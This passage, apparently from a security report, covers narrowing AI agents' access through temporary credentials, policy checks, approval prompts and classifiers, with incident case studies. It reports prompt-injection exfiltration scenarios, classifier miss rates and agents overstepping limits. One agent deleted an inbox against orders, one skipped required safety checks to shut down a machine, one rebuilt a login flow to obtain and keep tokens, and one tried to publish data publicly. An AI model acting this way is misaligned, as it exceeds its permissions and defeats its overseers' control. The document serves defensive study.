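cost = stiffness × sum of (operation weight × repetition factor)

The operation weights are the same 1, 3 and 9 as in the blast-radius score. Stiffness is 1.5 if the session has had one of the three Rule of Two properties and 3 if it has had two. The issuer refuses any request that would add the third. The repetition factor starts at 1, rises with each request and falls back over time, so requests made in a burst quickly count for more.

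A session keeps its properties even after the agent gives up the access that added them. An agent that has read private code therefore can't give up that access and then publish, because the code may still be in its memory. Sub-agents share their parent's budget and properties, so an agent can't avoid the limits by handing work to a sub-agent.

In one example, the assistant has to repair a failing build in a public repository. It starts with one property, because it reads issues that strangers can write:

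1. At minute 40, it borrows permission to read the code. This costs 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute, or 9 units over six minutes.
2. At minute 46, it has found the fault and borrows write access. Writing to a public repository adds a second property, so the stiffness rises to 3. With the repetition factor, the two permissions together cost about 14 units a minute.
3. At minute 52, it has pushed the fix and returns both permissions. The second stage has cost about 84 units.

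The total is 93 units, and the assistant held write access for 6 minutes. If it had borrowed both permissions for 20 minutes at the start, the total would have been 12 × 20 = 240 units, and it would have held write access for all 20 minutes.

Most of that difference comes from returning the access early. If the assistant had borrowed both permissions at minute 40 and returned them at minute 52, its total would have been 12 × 12 = 144 units. Returning access on time therefore cuts the total by 96 units, and waiting to request write access cuts it by another 51. An owner who can't build the whole system could still get much of this benefit by revoking tokens as soon as each task ends.

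A second example simulates an attack in which a public issue contains instructions for the assistant to collect private code and publish it. The assistant borrows read access to eight private repositories, one per minute, and its budget use climbs from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute. The remaining budget doesn't cover a ninth, so the issuer sends the owner a single request that eventually lists 22 repositories. When the budget runs out, the issuer withdraws all eight permissions, but the assistant has already held each for 11 to 18 minutes, long enough to copy the code. Only the ceiling prevents the leak, by refusing the attempt to publish.

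Nobody has tested the whole system. Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers to illustrate the idea, and the staged repair assumes that the assistant tries to save its budget. The closest evidence is their experiment with privilege labels. The labels reduced the use of broad tools, but they showed agents a fixed cost and enforced nothing. The ceiling would also block some legitimate work, such as moving private code to a public repository, unless the owner approved an exception. An attacker could use up the budget to stop the agent from working.

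### How task-based access fails

Some requests are too vague for a narrow permission. One of the original AgentDojo tasks asks the agent to add a new colleague to the "necessary" Slack channels. No model can tell from that word which channels to allow. PAuth asks the user in such cases, which is safe but slow. A system that guesses may allow every channel, and the owner won't notice because the task succeeds.

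Surapani and colleagues warn that a compromised prompt may also request more access than the task needs. PAuth and Progent both assume that the user's request is trustworthy, which fails for the support-triage agent because its tasks arrive as tickets from strangers. If a model derived permissions from a ticket's text, a customer could write a ticket that appeared to require every customer record. The issuer should instead use the ticket number to find the one customer concerned.

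PAuth's way of completing vague requests carries a related risk. If a request refers to an email address in a file, the agent can look up the address, add it to the request and highlight it for the user to confirm. An attacker who has changed the address in the file succeeds if the user confirms without checking. Parkinson and colleagues recommend basing the explanations shown to an owner on facts the issuer holds, such as the task and the permissions requested, because an attacker may control the agent's own explanation.

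Temporary credentials don't limit any access the agent has outside the issuer. If the coding agent's machine also holds an administrator key to the customer database, the agent can use that key at any time, however carefully the issuer grants access to repositories. Parkinson and colleagues call full coverage, meaning that all access goes through the issuer, the most demanding assumption behind their guarantees. The owner should therefore inventory the agent's effective authority first, then remove every old credential before relying on temporary ones.

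Slow revocation can make a short grant of access last much longer than intended. In Exchange Online, revocation can take up to two hours to take effect, so a 20-minute grant could last up to two hours and 20 minutes. If a service accepts revoked tokens until they expire, access lasts until the token expires.

Even instant revocation is too late to prevent harm done in seconds, such as deleting a database. Shortening access helps more against credential theft. Suppose an agent repairs ten builds a day and holds write access for 6 minutes each time. A thief who copies its credentials at a random moment has about a 4% chance of getting a token that can write. Shortening access helps less against prompt injection, because the agent reads the hostile text while it is working, when its access is active. Limiting which resources a task can reach is therefore a better defence against injection than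 limiting how long the access lasts.

### When to keep standing access

Standing access is usually better when a job needs the same narrow permissions all day. Once its owner has narrowed its grants, the support-triage agent only reads a few fields about customers with open tickets and changes labels. With per-task access, it would have to borrow those permissions again for almost every ticket. If the issuer failed, the agent would stop working, and if someone compromised the issuer, it could hand out access to anything it can lend. That risk is worth taking to avoid standing access to 50 repositories, but not to avoid standing permission to label tickets.

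The customer records are a closer decision. The database view exposes 5% of customers at any moment, while a loan for each ticket would expose one record at a time and prevent a thief from gradually collecting the records of everyone who asks for help. The loans may be worth the extra work if the ticket system can request them automatically. But if somebody would have to build and maintain an issuer just for this, the view is probably good enough, as long as its credential expires quickly.

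Temporary access suits work that varies, happens rarely or needs powerful permissions. For example, an agent that opens the finance archive once a year doesn't need standing access for the other 364 days. The sales-report agent is easier to handle than the coding agent because its runs are predictable. A scheduler can turn its read access on when a run starts and off when it ends, so no model has to decide what the task needs.

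Frequent borrowing can justify standing access. Parkinson and colleagues suggest reviewing the issuer's log and proposing to add a permission to the baseline if the agent has borrowed it in a set share of recent tasks. They treat frequent use as a reason for the owner to review the permission, not as proof that the agent can safely hold it permanently. An agent that reads one repository in most of its tasks could reasonably keep that access, but if it deploys code to production just as often, the owner may still want it to request that permission each time.

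## What policy checks achieve when the grants stay broad

The support-triage agent's new database role may take weeks to design and test. Until it's ready, the agent's owner could leave the broad grants in place and put policy checks in front of them. A common objection is that these checks add friction and remove little risk.

The objection is that a broad grant allows many actions, and whoever writes the checks has to anticipate all of them and every route to them. With an administrator's credential, the agent can create accounts, change other people's permissions, delete tables and export every record. A credential that can only read one view needs no rule about deleting tables, because the database already blocks it. More possible actions also mean more alerts to investigate and more approval prompts to answer, and people who answer many prompts stop reading them. If a check wrongly allows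 an action, the agent can still use the full grant to carry it out.

### How accurate a check has to be

Suppose that harm is proportional to the blast-radius score, and that a check misses the same share of harmful actions on every system:

remaining harm = score × miss rate

The support-triage agent scores 48 with its original grants and 6.17 after narrowing. A check inside the agent that misses 20% of harmful actions gives these results:

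| How the harm starts | Broad grants | Broad grants with check | Narrow grants | Narrow grants with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent errs or follows a hidden instruction | 48 | 9.6 | 6.17 | 1.23 |
| A thief uses the token outside the agent | 48 | 48 | 6.17 | 6.17 |

Narrowing the grants alone leaves less harm than the policy check alone. The check does better only if it misses less than 12.9% (6.17 ÷ 48) of harmful actions. The check also does nothing about a token used outside the agent, so if token theft accounts for more than 12.9% of the expected harm, even a check that never misses leaves more harm than narrowing does.

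However, a check can remove a lot of risk when the grants are broad. This one removes 38.4 points of harm from mistakes and hidden instructions over the broad grants, but only 4.94 over the narrow ones. A check therefore helps most before the grants are narrowed, even though narrowing is the better remedy. The check doesn't change the blast radius, which stays at 48.

The break-even point also depends on the operation weights. With equal weights for reading, writing and administering, it rises to 21.7%, and the check that misses 20% does slightly better than narrowing the grants. With weights of 1, 10 and 100, it falls to 5.5%.

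A policy check is less effective against repeated attempts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on agents' permission requests, notes that agents are designed to look for another path after a refusal. If a check misses 20% of attempts and each attempt is independent, at least one of three attempts gets through 48.8% of the time. To match narrowing the grants against three attempts, the check would have to miss less than about 4.5% of them. Real attempts aren't independent, since a check that blocks one command will probably block a similar one, so the true requirement is between 4.5% and the 12.9% that applies to a single attempt.

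### What people catch when they approve actions

The most familiar check is to have a person approve each action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to prompt the user for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of these prompts.

The approval rate isn't an error rate, because most of the actions were probably harmless. If 10 of 1,000 proposed actions are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 990, or 99%. A reviewer who approves 930 may have stopped all 10 harmful actions or none. Measuring errors requires knowing which actions should have been refused.

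Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that meets this condition. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

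If the support-triage agent's reviewer did as badly as the testers, approval prompts would lower the agent's score from 48 to 41.5. But Anthropic was arguing for replacing the prompts, and the testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they may have been less careful than people are with their own code.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found that people caught considerably more. In the study, 113 participants without software backgrounds each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. They also wrongly denied 5.9% of the actions the task required, or roughly two actions for every three people.

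Yan's simulated day was short and included many unwanted actions. Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command in a session that could include dozens of routine prompts, which is closer to how people use a coding agent. A user might also welcome some of the actions Yan counted as unwanted, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Most participants approved that call, so an approval wasn't always a mistake. Even taking the 59.6% at face value, approval would leave 19.4 of the support-triage agent's 48 points, about three times what narrowing leaves.

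Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day, and they approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. After statistical adjustment, the share of unwanted actions they blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower than in the group that decided on everything. The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10.9 but didn't reliably reduce the total time, including the time spent writing the rules.

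For private information, "never" would have blocked only unwanted actions, yet 23 of the 35 people in the group chose "ask". That was reasonable, because they didn't know in advance which actions a rule would cover. But setting every rule to "ask" postpones the decision and doesn't limit the agent.

The prompts also take time. Participants who decided on every action spent 142.1 seconds on 18 actions, or about 8 seconds each. At that rate, an agent that proposed 1,000 changes a day would keep a reviewer busy for more than two hours, assuming the reviewer didn't speed up by paying less attention.

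Reviewers usually do get faster. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity both identify this approval fatigue as a central weakness of approving actions one by one. It also warns of attacks designed to tire reviewers out. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a guard that prompts a person for approval 300 times can produce a worse outcome than one that does so five times, because the person approves the dangerous request out of habit. That argument rests on modelling, not tests on people, but the drop from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers is consistent with it.

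Tired users also switch the check off. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with prompts bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them the user had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

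There is good evidence that approval prompts cause friction and that this friction makes the prompts less effective. But the evidence that broad grants cause the friction is indirect, because tools can also prompt for approval of actions that the job needs. None of these studies compared how many prompts the same agent triggered under broad and narrow grants.

### What a classifier catches

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and open-source systems, finds that commercial agents tend to offer AI guardrails as the only alternative to constant requests. Claude Code's auto mode is an example. It hands most approvals to a classifier, here a model that decides whether an action may go ahead:

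1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file reads, run without review. So do edits to files inside the project.
2. For other actions, a fast filter answers yes or no and leans towards blocking.
3. If the filter objects, the model considers the same action again with more reasoning.
4. If the model still objects, the agent gets the reason and can try something safer. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

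The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the text the agent has read, so neither can argue it into a bad decision. In March, Anthropic published these error rates:

| Test | Fast filter alone | Whole classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, from 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Harmful actions missed, from 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
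| Attempts to send data out missed, from 1,000 invented cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In the 52 real cases, an agent did more than its user wanted, usually while trying to help. At a miss rate of 17%, the classifier would leave 8.2 of the support-triage agent's points, more than narrowing the grants would. At 5.7%, it would leave 2.7, fewer than narrowing would. But the 17% is based on only about nine missed actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%, which is too wide a range to show whether it is above or below 12.9%.

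The fast filter alone would beat the break-even point in both tests, but it would wrongly block about 850 of every 10,000 harmless actions instead of 40. A team can therefore reduce the risk further if it accepts more wrongly blocked actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. For example, it treated a vague request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the change's history.

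Vague requests can make the errors far more common. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave auto mode 128 tasks whose purpose was clear but whose permitted targets or risks were not. It missed 81.0% of the actions that exceeded what was permitted. More than a third of all changes were edits inside the project, which skip the classifier, and agents often used these edits to achieve the same effect as an unavailable command. Among the 160 actions the classifier evaluated, it missed 70.3% of those that exceeded what was permitted and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. The tasks were deliberately difficult, so Ji and colleagues don't regard their result as contradicting Anthropic's figures for ordinary use.

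A check can also miss effects that a command's text doesn't reveal. In *Shall We Approve?* (2026), auto mode allowed a database migration that the user had asked for, but the command also deleted three tables. The paper's system first ran the command in an isolated copy and reported that the database shrank from 32 to 20 kilobytes, which was enough evidence to block the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration. The report didn't slow approval, which took a median of 3.2 seconds with it and 3.3 seconds without it.

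By August, Anthropic's own results were better. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands shown to testers, a miss rate of 11%. At that rate, the check would leave 5.3 of the 48 points, slightly less than narrowing. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, also attacked the classifier with invented misbehaviour, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. On these figures, a good classifier can match or beat narrowing when the harm comes through the agent.

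But the same results may not hold for a support agent. The testers' prompts contained clearly dangerous commands, which are easier to recognize than an agent overstepping its permissions while trying to help. Auto mode also treats the user's messages as the source of permission, while the support-triage agent's tasks come from strangers. An organization would have to measure the miss rate on its own tickets.

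Another widely noticed result provides little evidence about the check itself. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, made 720 prompt injection attempts against each of three recent Claude models running auto mode, and none succeeded. But without auto mode or other added safeguards, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%, so nearly all the resistance came from the models. Willison (2026) wants more independent confirmation before concluding that Anthropic has solved the problem.

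Auto mode weakens the claim about friction, because it replaces prompts instead of adding them. A wrong refusal usually leads to one retry. Gusto, a payroll software company that uses auto mode, reports a refusal in about 10% of sessions. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Comparing organizations with broad and narrow access

Teleport (2026), which sells access controls, published a survey of 205 security and platform leaders, whom a market research company interviewed in December 2025. Their organizations had 500 to 10,000 employees (InfoQ, 2026). Among organizations with over-privileged AI, 76% had an incident or strongly suspected one, compared with 17% of those with least-privilege access.

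Teleport concludes that least privilege can reduce incidents by up to 4.5 times, but the survey shows only a correlation. Organizations that run more AI, in more important systems, may grant it more access and also have more incidents. Respondents who have had an incident may also be more likely to describe their AI's access as excessive.

Teleport's report, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates*, found that access predicts incidents better than industry, maturity or confidence does. This doesn't establish that broad access causes them. The same survey found incidents at 72% of organizations that were confident in their AI deployments and 33% of the others, and confidence is unlikely to cause most of that difference directly. How much AI an organization uses could explain both results. The survey is a reason to investigate broad access,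 but it can't show whether narrowing access works better than policy checks because it doesn't compare them.

### The Drift token theft

The August 2025 theft of tokens from Drift, Salesloft's chat agent, tests both remedies against an attacker who didn't need the agent. CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* reports that the attackers got into Salesloft's GitHub account as early as March. They later reached Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens, which they used for ten days in August to copy customers' data. Hunters' *Salesloft Drift OAuth Token Compromise Impacting Salesforce and Integrated Systems* (2025) reports that in some cases they deleted Salesforce jobs to hide their tracks.

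A prompt filter or approval step inside Drift wouldn't have stopped any of this, because the attackers' requests didn't go through Drift. Narrower tokens would have reduced the loss. The security company Zscaler lost customers' names, contact details and licensing information, along with the text of some support cases. A sales chat agent plausibly needs contact details but not support cases, so a token limited to what it needs would have protected the cases, though probably not the contact details.

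Removing the grant earlier would have prevented Zscaler's loss. The company had stopped using Drift in July but left Drift's token active until the end of August to make sure nothing still depended on it. A few days of monitoring would normally have been enough. Zscaler revoked the token after an alert from Salesforce, a week after the theft had ended.

Okta, which sells identity software, also used Drift but lost no data. According to Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025), attackers tried to use a stolen Drift token to access Okta's Salesforce account. Salesforce blocked the request because it came from outside the network addresses Okta had approved. The integration was connected and the token was valid, so the address check worked without anyone narrowing the grant. It also protected more than a narrower token would have, since that token would still have exposed whatever data it covered.

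The check worked because Salesforce enforced it on every request made with the token, whether or not Drift's agent was involved. It protected Okta again in the autumn, when attackers stole tokens from Gainsight, another of its suppliers. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) notes that both suppliers had published the network addresses they used, so other customers could have set the same limit.

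Setting such limits takes considerable work, however. Okta had to route its employees through a company network, and its security chief told CyberScoop that the process can take days or weeks of testing. Many online services don't offer these limits at all.

An attacker can also get around a limit on network addresses by sending requests from an approved one. The attackers had reached Drift's own cloud environment, and requests sent from there might have come from such an address. Another control, DPoP, ties a token to a secret key held by the client that requested it, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. Neither control stops an agent that follows a hidden instruction, because the agent uses its own token from its usual address. In SC Media's *Okta's new mission* (2025), Matt Immler, a regional security chief at Okta, credits the company's controls with keeping it safe but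 still advises other organizations to limit the scope of agents' tokens. After the theft, Salesloft (2025) both cut privileges to the lowest level needed and improved its logging.

### An emptied inbox and a stopped machine

Two other incidents involved no thief. In the first, which Yan recounts, an AI safety researcher told an open-source agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to.

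Her instruction was part of the prompt, and nothing outside the model enforced it. If the agent's job was only to read and sort mail, a credential without permission to delete would have prevented the loss. If the job included clearing out old messages, the agent still didn't need to delete them permanently. Gmail, for example, has a scope that lets a program move messages to the bin but not permanently delete them, although that scope also allows sending.

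An approval prompt enforced by the software would have helped at the start, when she was probably paying attention, but it would have been less reliable after a hundred deletions. A cap that stopped the agent after 20 deletions would have limited the damage without requiring a person or model to judge whether each message mattered.

Narrower grants would have helped less in the second incident. Microsoft runs an agent that investigates and repairs problems in its Azure cloud service. Its instructions required five safety checks before it shut down a virtual machine. The logging service failed after the third check. The agent matched the situation to a past case in which a shutdown had been safe, and shut the machine down anyway.

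The agent's job included shutting down machines, so it couldn't have done the job without that permission. Limiting it to certain machines would have protected the others but not those on the list. A rule enforced outside the agent could have blocked the shutdown command until five passes were recorded. Checking for those passes doesn't require a model, and an old case wouldn't have counted as a substitute.

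Microsoft had an approval policy, but the command took a path that the policy didn't cover. When a grant is broad, one uncovered path can defeat a sound rule. Microsoft has since found another gap, now closed, that let an agent achieve a blocked effect through a different tool. In production, Microsoft now lets the agent read without asking, requires a person's approval for changes and blocks deletions. It considers this safe but crude, because restarting a test machine needs the same approval as restarting a critical one.

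### Misuse of access the job needs

After narrowing, 6 of the support-triage agent's 6.17 points come from labelling and routing tickets. The agent's permissions can't be narrowed further without taking away its main task. If a hostile ticket causes the agent to mark hundreds of urgent complaints as spam, every change is within those permissions. Only a check can help, such as an alert when the share of tickets with one label suddenly rises.

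This problem is more serious for the coding agent. It may need to write to a repository all day, and any scope that allows a repair also allows a backdoor. Tests and a colleague's review have to tell the two apart. Auto mode also stopped some misuse of this kind inside Anthropic. For example, after a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site.

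Other successes of auto mode point to excess access. Someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and it tried to assign a role with full administrative control. The classifier caught the mistake, but the agent evidently had enough authority to attempt it. Had the agent been able to assign only a few approved roles, the attempt would have failed even if the classifier had missed it. A blocked action can therefore suggest which permissions to narrow next.

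Where a check runs also affects how much it achieves. In an early test of Microsoft's agent, its GitHub token expired. The agent read the source code of the software that managed its logins, rebuilt the login procedure and got a researcher to complete it. It then saved the new tokens for later use. Microsoft responded by running the agent's code on a separate virtual machine that holds no real credentials. A proxy outside that machine adds a credential to a request only after checking the request's destination and operation.

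In 2026, agents also reached systems that nobody had granted them access to. Scoping alone doesn't prevent this because it limits only granted access.

### Which checks to run first

The claim holds for approval prompts that appear at every step, and for any check inside an agent when the danger is a stolen token. It fails when the target system enforces the check on every use of a token, when a classifier's measured miss rate is below the break-even point, or when the job needs the access. An owner who is still narrowing grants should therefore start with checks that work quickly or will remain useful once the grants are narrow.

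The first is to limit where tokens work, if the service supports it. The customer database should accept the support-triage agent's credential only from the connector's address, so that a stolen credential won't work from anywhere else during the weeks when it is most powerful.

The owner can also refuse every tool call that isn't on a short list of allowed operations. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports that specialists from AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organization, consider this the most important pattern for securing agents. It takes little extra work, because the owner needs the same list to narrow the grant. The owner also doesn't have to predict every harmful action, which is the hardest part of checking a broad grant. The program that applies the list has to hold the token, or the agent may be able to bypass the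 check.

For irreversible actions, the same guidance recommends backups that the agent's credentials can't reach and a person's approval for high-impact actions. Approval works best when reviewers see only a few such requests, each showing what the action would do. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual requests, which suggests that people examine larger decisions more closely, though some may prefer a different plan. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests occasionally planting known errors, and an organization can test its reviewers by counting how many they catch.

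| Check | When to add it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on where a token works | Now | Covers theft, and remains useful after narrowing |
| A list of permitted tool calls | Now | Uses the same list of operations as the narrow grant |
| Separate backups, and caps on deletions or payments | Now | Limit the loss even if nobody notices the mistake |
| Approval of a few irreversible actions | Now | Few enough for people to read |
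| A classifier for agents that run without prompts | Now, if the product includes one | Better than no check, with little friction |
| Rules for permissions that will soon go | Don't write them | The target system will refuse these actions itself |
| Approval of every action | Avoid it | Uses up attention and catches little |
| Alerts for unusual behaviour | Collect logs now, tune after narrowing | Normal behaviour will change with the grants |

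The AWS and SANS specialists advise collecting at least 30 days of normal activity before tuning alerts. If the owner tunes them before the agent is limited to one view and one folder, many will need tuning again afterward. DataRobot, which sells AI software, argues in *How much guardrail does your AI agent need?* that every check uses time, computing power or attention, so the strongest ones belong where a failure would be hardest to reverse.

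Whether to build an interim check should depend on how long it will take to narrow the grant. Removing the support-triage agent's permission to send mail takes minutes, less time than writing a rule about which messages it may send. That leaves the agent with a blast-radius score of 42 points, 27 of them from the database. If the new database role will take a month, a list of permitted calls is worth adding on the first day. Even if the list let through 20% of harmful actions, it would cut the expected harm through the agent from 42 points to 8.4 until the role was ready.

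## Keeping grants narrow and checking that the work is done

Narrowing the support-triage agent's grants cut its score from 48 to 6.17, but the score can easily rise again. If the support team later wants the agent to send replies, someone will restore its mailbox access, and probably nobody will remove that access when the agent stops sending them. Yelp's *TTL as a Service* (2018), an account by the business-review company's security engineers, observes that people complain about missing access but never ask to have any removed.

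Researchers have also paid more attention to granting access than to ending it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep memory between tasks, found ways to grant and check permissions but almost none to let them expire or to revoke them when circumstances change. *How Agents Ask for Permission* found that most of the five commercial agents it examined let users change earlier permissions, which few research systems allow.

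### How access grows back

Excess permissions include those a task never needed and those it no longer needs. *CreepScope* measures the two separately. It replayed 12 invented workflows and, at each step, counted the available permissions that no remaining step needed. With full access, these counts added up to an average of 104.33 per workflow, of which 91.33 came from permissions the task never needed and 13 from permissions it had finished using. Limiting access to what the whole task needed removed the 91.33 but left all 13. Removing those as well required ending each permission after its last use.

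The researchers built the workflows and decided in advance what each step needed, so the figures don't show how common either kind is. The figures do show that narrowing permissions accurately won't stop old ones from building up. In a separate test on one small model, the researchers planted an instruction to send a second email to an outside address. The agent tried every time, and succeeded in all nine runs where it still had permission to send and in none of the three where that permission had ended.

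Over months, access tends to grow back in five ways:

| Cause | Sign |
|---|---|
| Someone gives the agent a new task | A permission that the written purpose doesn't explain |
| A new connector version does more | Tools or scopes that differ from those in the inventory |
| Someone fixes a failed call with a broader scope | A wider grant soon after a refusal in the target system's log |
| The owner leaves or changes jobs | An active grant whose owner has a closed account or works in another department |
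| A pilot becomes permanent | Daily use after the planned end date, or live data behind an account named "test" |

A connector update may not trigger a new consent screen. If the token already covers a whole service, any tool the update adds will work immediately. The owner should therefore compare the list of tools as well as the scopes.

Failed calls are a well-documented cause of overly broad grants. *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (2017) found that administrators often grant too much when they fix an access error, in many cases because they try one change after another until the error disappears. The study attributes this partly to error messages that don't show what was missing. An administrator can avoid granting too much by finding the refused operation in the target system's log and allowing only that operation.

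An agent's access can also grow without any new grant. In the Help Net Security interview, Immuta's Michael Scott says privilege creep in agents differs from the gradual kind that affects employees. An agent may work for several people with different permissions, or create another agent to do part of a task. A reviewer who compares only lists of grants will miss this growth, so the effective list needs updating too.

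### Routine upkeep

Every grant should have an expiry date. Segment, a customer-data company, built a system that lends employees one cloud role at a time. Li explains in *Access Service* that an employee can request a role for between one day and four weeks, and a colleague who works closely with the system approves the request. For everyday roles, the expiry date can move later each time the employee uses the role. Segment doesn't allow this for its more sensitive roles.

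Extending an agent's access each time it is used is risky, because an agent that runs every night will keep its access forever, even if it no longer needs it. A thief using the agent's token would extend the access too. Fixed expiry dates are safer, perhaps three months for write or admin access and a year for narrow read access. The system should warn the owner a couple of weeks before a grant expires, so that they don't first find out from a failed job.

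Each grant also needs an owner who can respond to that warning. As a general rule, every agent at Microsoft must have two owners, one of them a full-time employee (Powers, Jangir and Johnson, 2026, in *How Microsoft Does IT*). Microsoft's policy is to delete agents that have no owner or break the rules, though it doesn't enforce ownership for the simplest agents, which only retrieve information. As of April 2026, it hadn't settled how to automate some of this. A second owner is useful even in a small company, because someone is still responsible for the agent if the other owner resigns.

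The owners should review an agent's access whenever one of these changes:

- its task, model or connector version
- its owner
- the data it can reach, including anything newly shared with its groups
- the agents it exchanges information with.

Immuta reviews agents before employees can publish them and again before it approves new integrations. Each review should repeat the test for dangerous combinations. An annual review can catch changes that nobody reported.

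Software can remove many unused permissions automatically. *Interview with Travis McPeak* (Farrow, 2018) describes how Netflix did this for its cloud applications. Each new application got a default set of permissions, and a program later removed the ones the application hadn't used. An abandoned application eventually lost all of its permissions. McPeak, who worked on the program, said this approach eventually produces perfect least-privilege policies because the application uses everything that remains. That claim is too strong for agents, which can use permissions they don't need.

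Rarely used permissions caused trouble at both Netflix and Yelp. Netflix excluded applications that needed them and reviewed those applications by hand. Yelp found that people were more willing to lose access they hadn't used for 90 days if they could get it back within a couple of hours. An agent running overnight can't easily ask for its access back, so if it needs a permission only for a yearly job, its owner should schedule that permission to start shortly before the job and end afterwards.

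Frequent temporary access needs a separate decision before it becomes standing access. Suppose the coding agent has borrowed write access to the same repository for 18 of its last 20 tasks. Making that access permanent would add only 0.18 points of standing access, but after 25 such decisions the agent would have 4.5 points, half of what it started with. The approver should therefore see the running total as well as the latest request, and should not be the person who asked for the access. The new grant should have its own expiry date.

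### When an employee leaves

A departing employee may own an agent, lend it a login or know one of its keys. Closing the employee's account deals with only some of this, and it can stop an agent that other people depend on. If the sales-report agent runs under an analyst's login, for example, closing the analyst's account stops the report, and the company may be tempted to reopen the account. It is better to work in this order:

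1. Search the inventory for the person as an owner, approver or account holder. Then check the target systems for anything the inventory missed. In Google Workspace, the admin console lists the apps that have accessed company data, along with the scopes and number of users for each app. The administrator can then open the employee's own account page to see which apps that person connected.
2. Decide which agents to keep. Microsoft's *Empowering employees and protecting your organization through agent governance* explains that the company deletes personal agents when their owner leaves, but keeps team agents if the team continues to confirm that it is responsible for them.
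3. Move each remaining agent to its own identity and give it a new owner. Connecting it to the new owner's personal login would change what it can reach. Microsoft advises a fresh review whenever an agent's owner changes.
4. Close the employee's account, end its sessions, and revoke its refresh tokens and app consents.
5. Replace every key that the employee could have read. A GitHub deploy key, which gives access to one repository, keeps working after the person who created it leaves. A Slack bot token can also outlast the employee who installed the app.
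6. Check the target systems' logs for successful requests made with the old credentials after the revocation.

The administrator should repeat the search a couple of days after the employee's last day, because Google says details of a newly authorized app typically take 24 to 48 hours to appear in the console.

### Acceptance tests that an outsider could run

The person who narrowed a workflow's access tends to test only the routes they already thought of. An internal auditor or someone from another team can test it more fairly. The tester needs the written list of operations, some dummy records and a way to send requests with the agent's credential.

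The tester should send those requests directly to the target system. If they ask the agent to do something forbidden and it declines, the refusal may come from the model, and the credential might still allow the action. For the support-triage agent, the tests could include:

| Request with the agent's credential | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Read a customer with an open ticket | Works |
| Read a dummy customer without one, through the view | Returns nothing |
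| Read the customer table directly | Refused |
| Read a help article | Works |
| Edit a help article, or open a file in another folder | Refused |
| Change the label on a test ticket | Works |
| Create, close or delete a test ticket | Refused |
| Send an email to a test address | Refused |

The permitted requests show that the credential is active, since an expired one would be refused everywhere. The tester should also use an administrator's account to confirm that the dummy customer exists. Otherwise, an empty result doesn't show that the view filtered it out.

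Testers can't try every forbidden operation, but they can use a random sample to estimate how many work. If a share *p* of the forbidden operations works, the chance that *n* independent random attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 5% and 59 attempts, that chance is 4.8%. A tester whose 59 attempts are all refused can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of the forbidden operations work. Those few could still include administering the database, so the tester should try every administrative or irreversible operation on dummy data and sample only the rest.

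The tester also has to send the before-and-after request from the switch-over with the old credential and confirm that the request fails. If the owner has already destroyed every known copy of that credential, the tester can instead check that it is no longer on the target system's list of active credentials.

Next, the agent itself should complete a set of normal and rare tasks with known answers.

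Finally, the tester compares the agent's effective authority with its written need:

excess = effective authority − written need

missing = written need − effective authority

The workflow passes if both sets are empty, or if every remaining item is an approved exception with an end date. The tester should work out the effective authority independently, because copying it from the owner's inventory would also copy any mistakes.

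### What organizations report about effort and breakage

The largest first-hand account, *Enhancing Microsoft 365 security by eliminating high-privilege access* (Kannan, 2025), describes Microsoft's project to stop its own applications from reading customer content without proof that they were acting for a particular user. More than 200 engineers helped fix over 1,000 cases. They reviewed how the applications used one another's data, retired older login methods and, in many cases, redesigned the systems. For example, an application that needed a few SharePoint sites got access to only those sites. Kannan doesn't say how long the work took or how much of their time the engineers spent on it.

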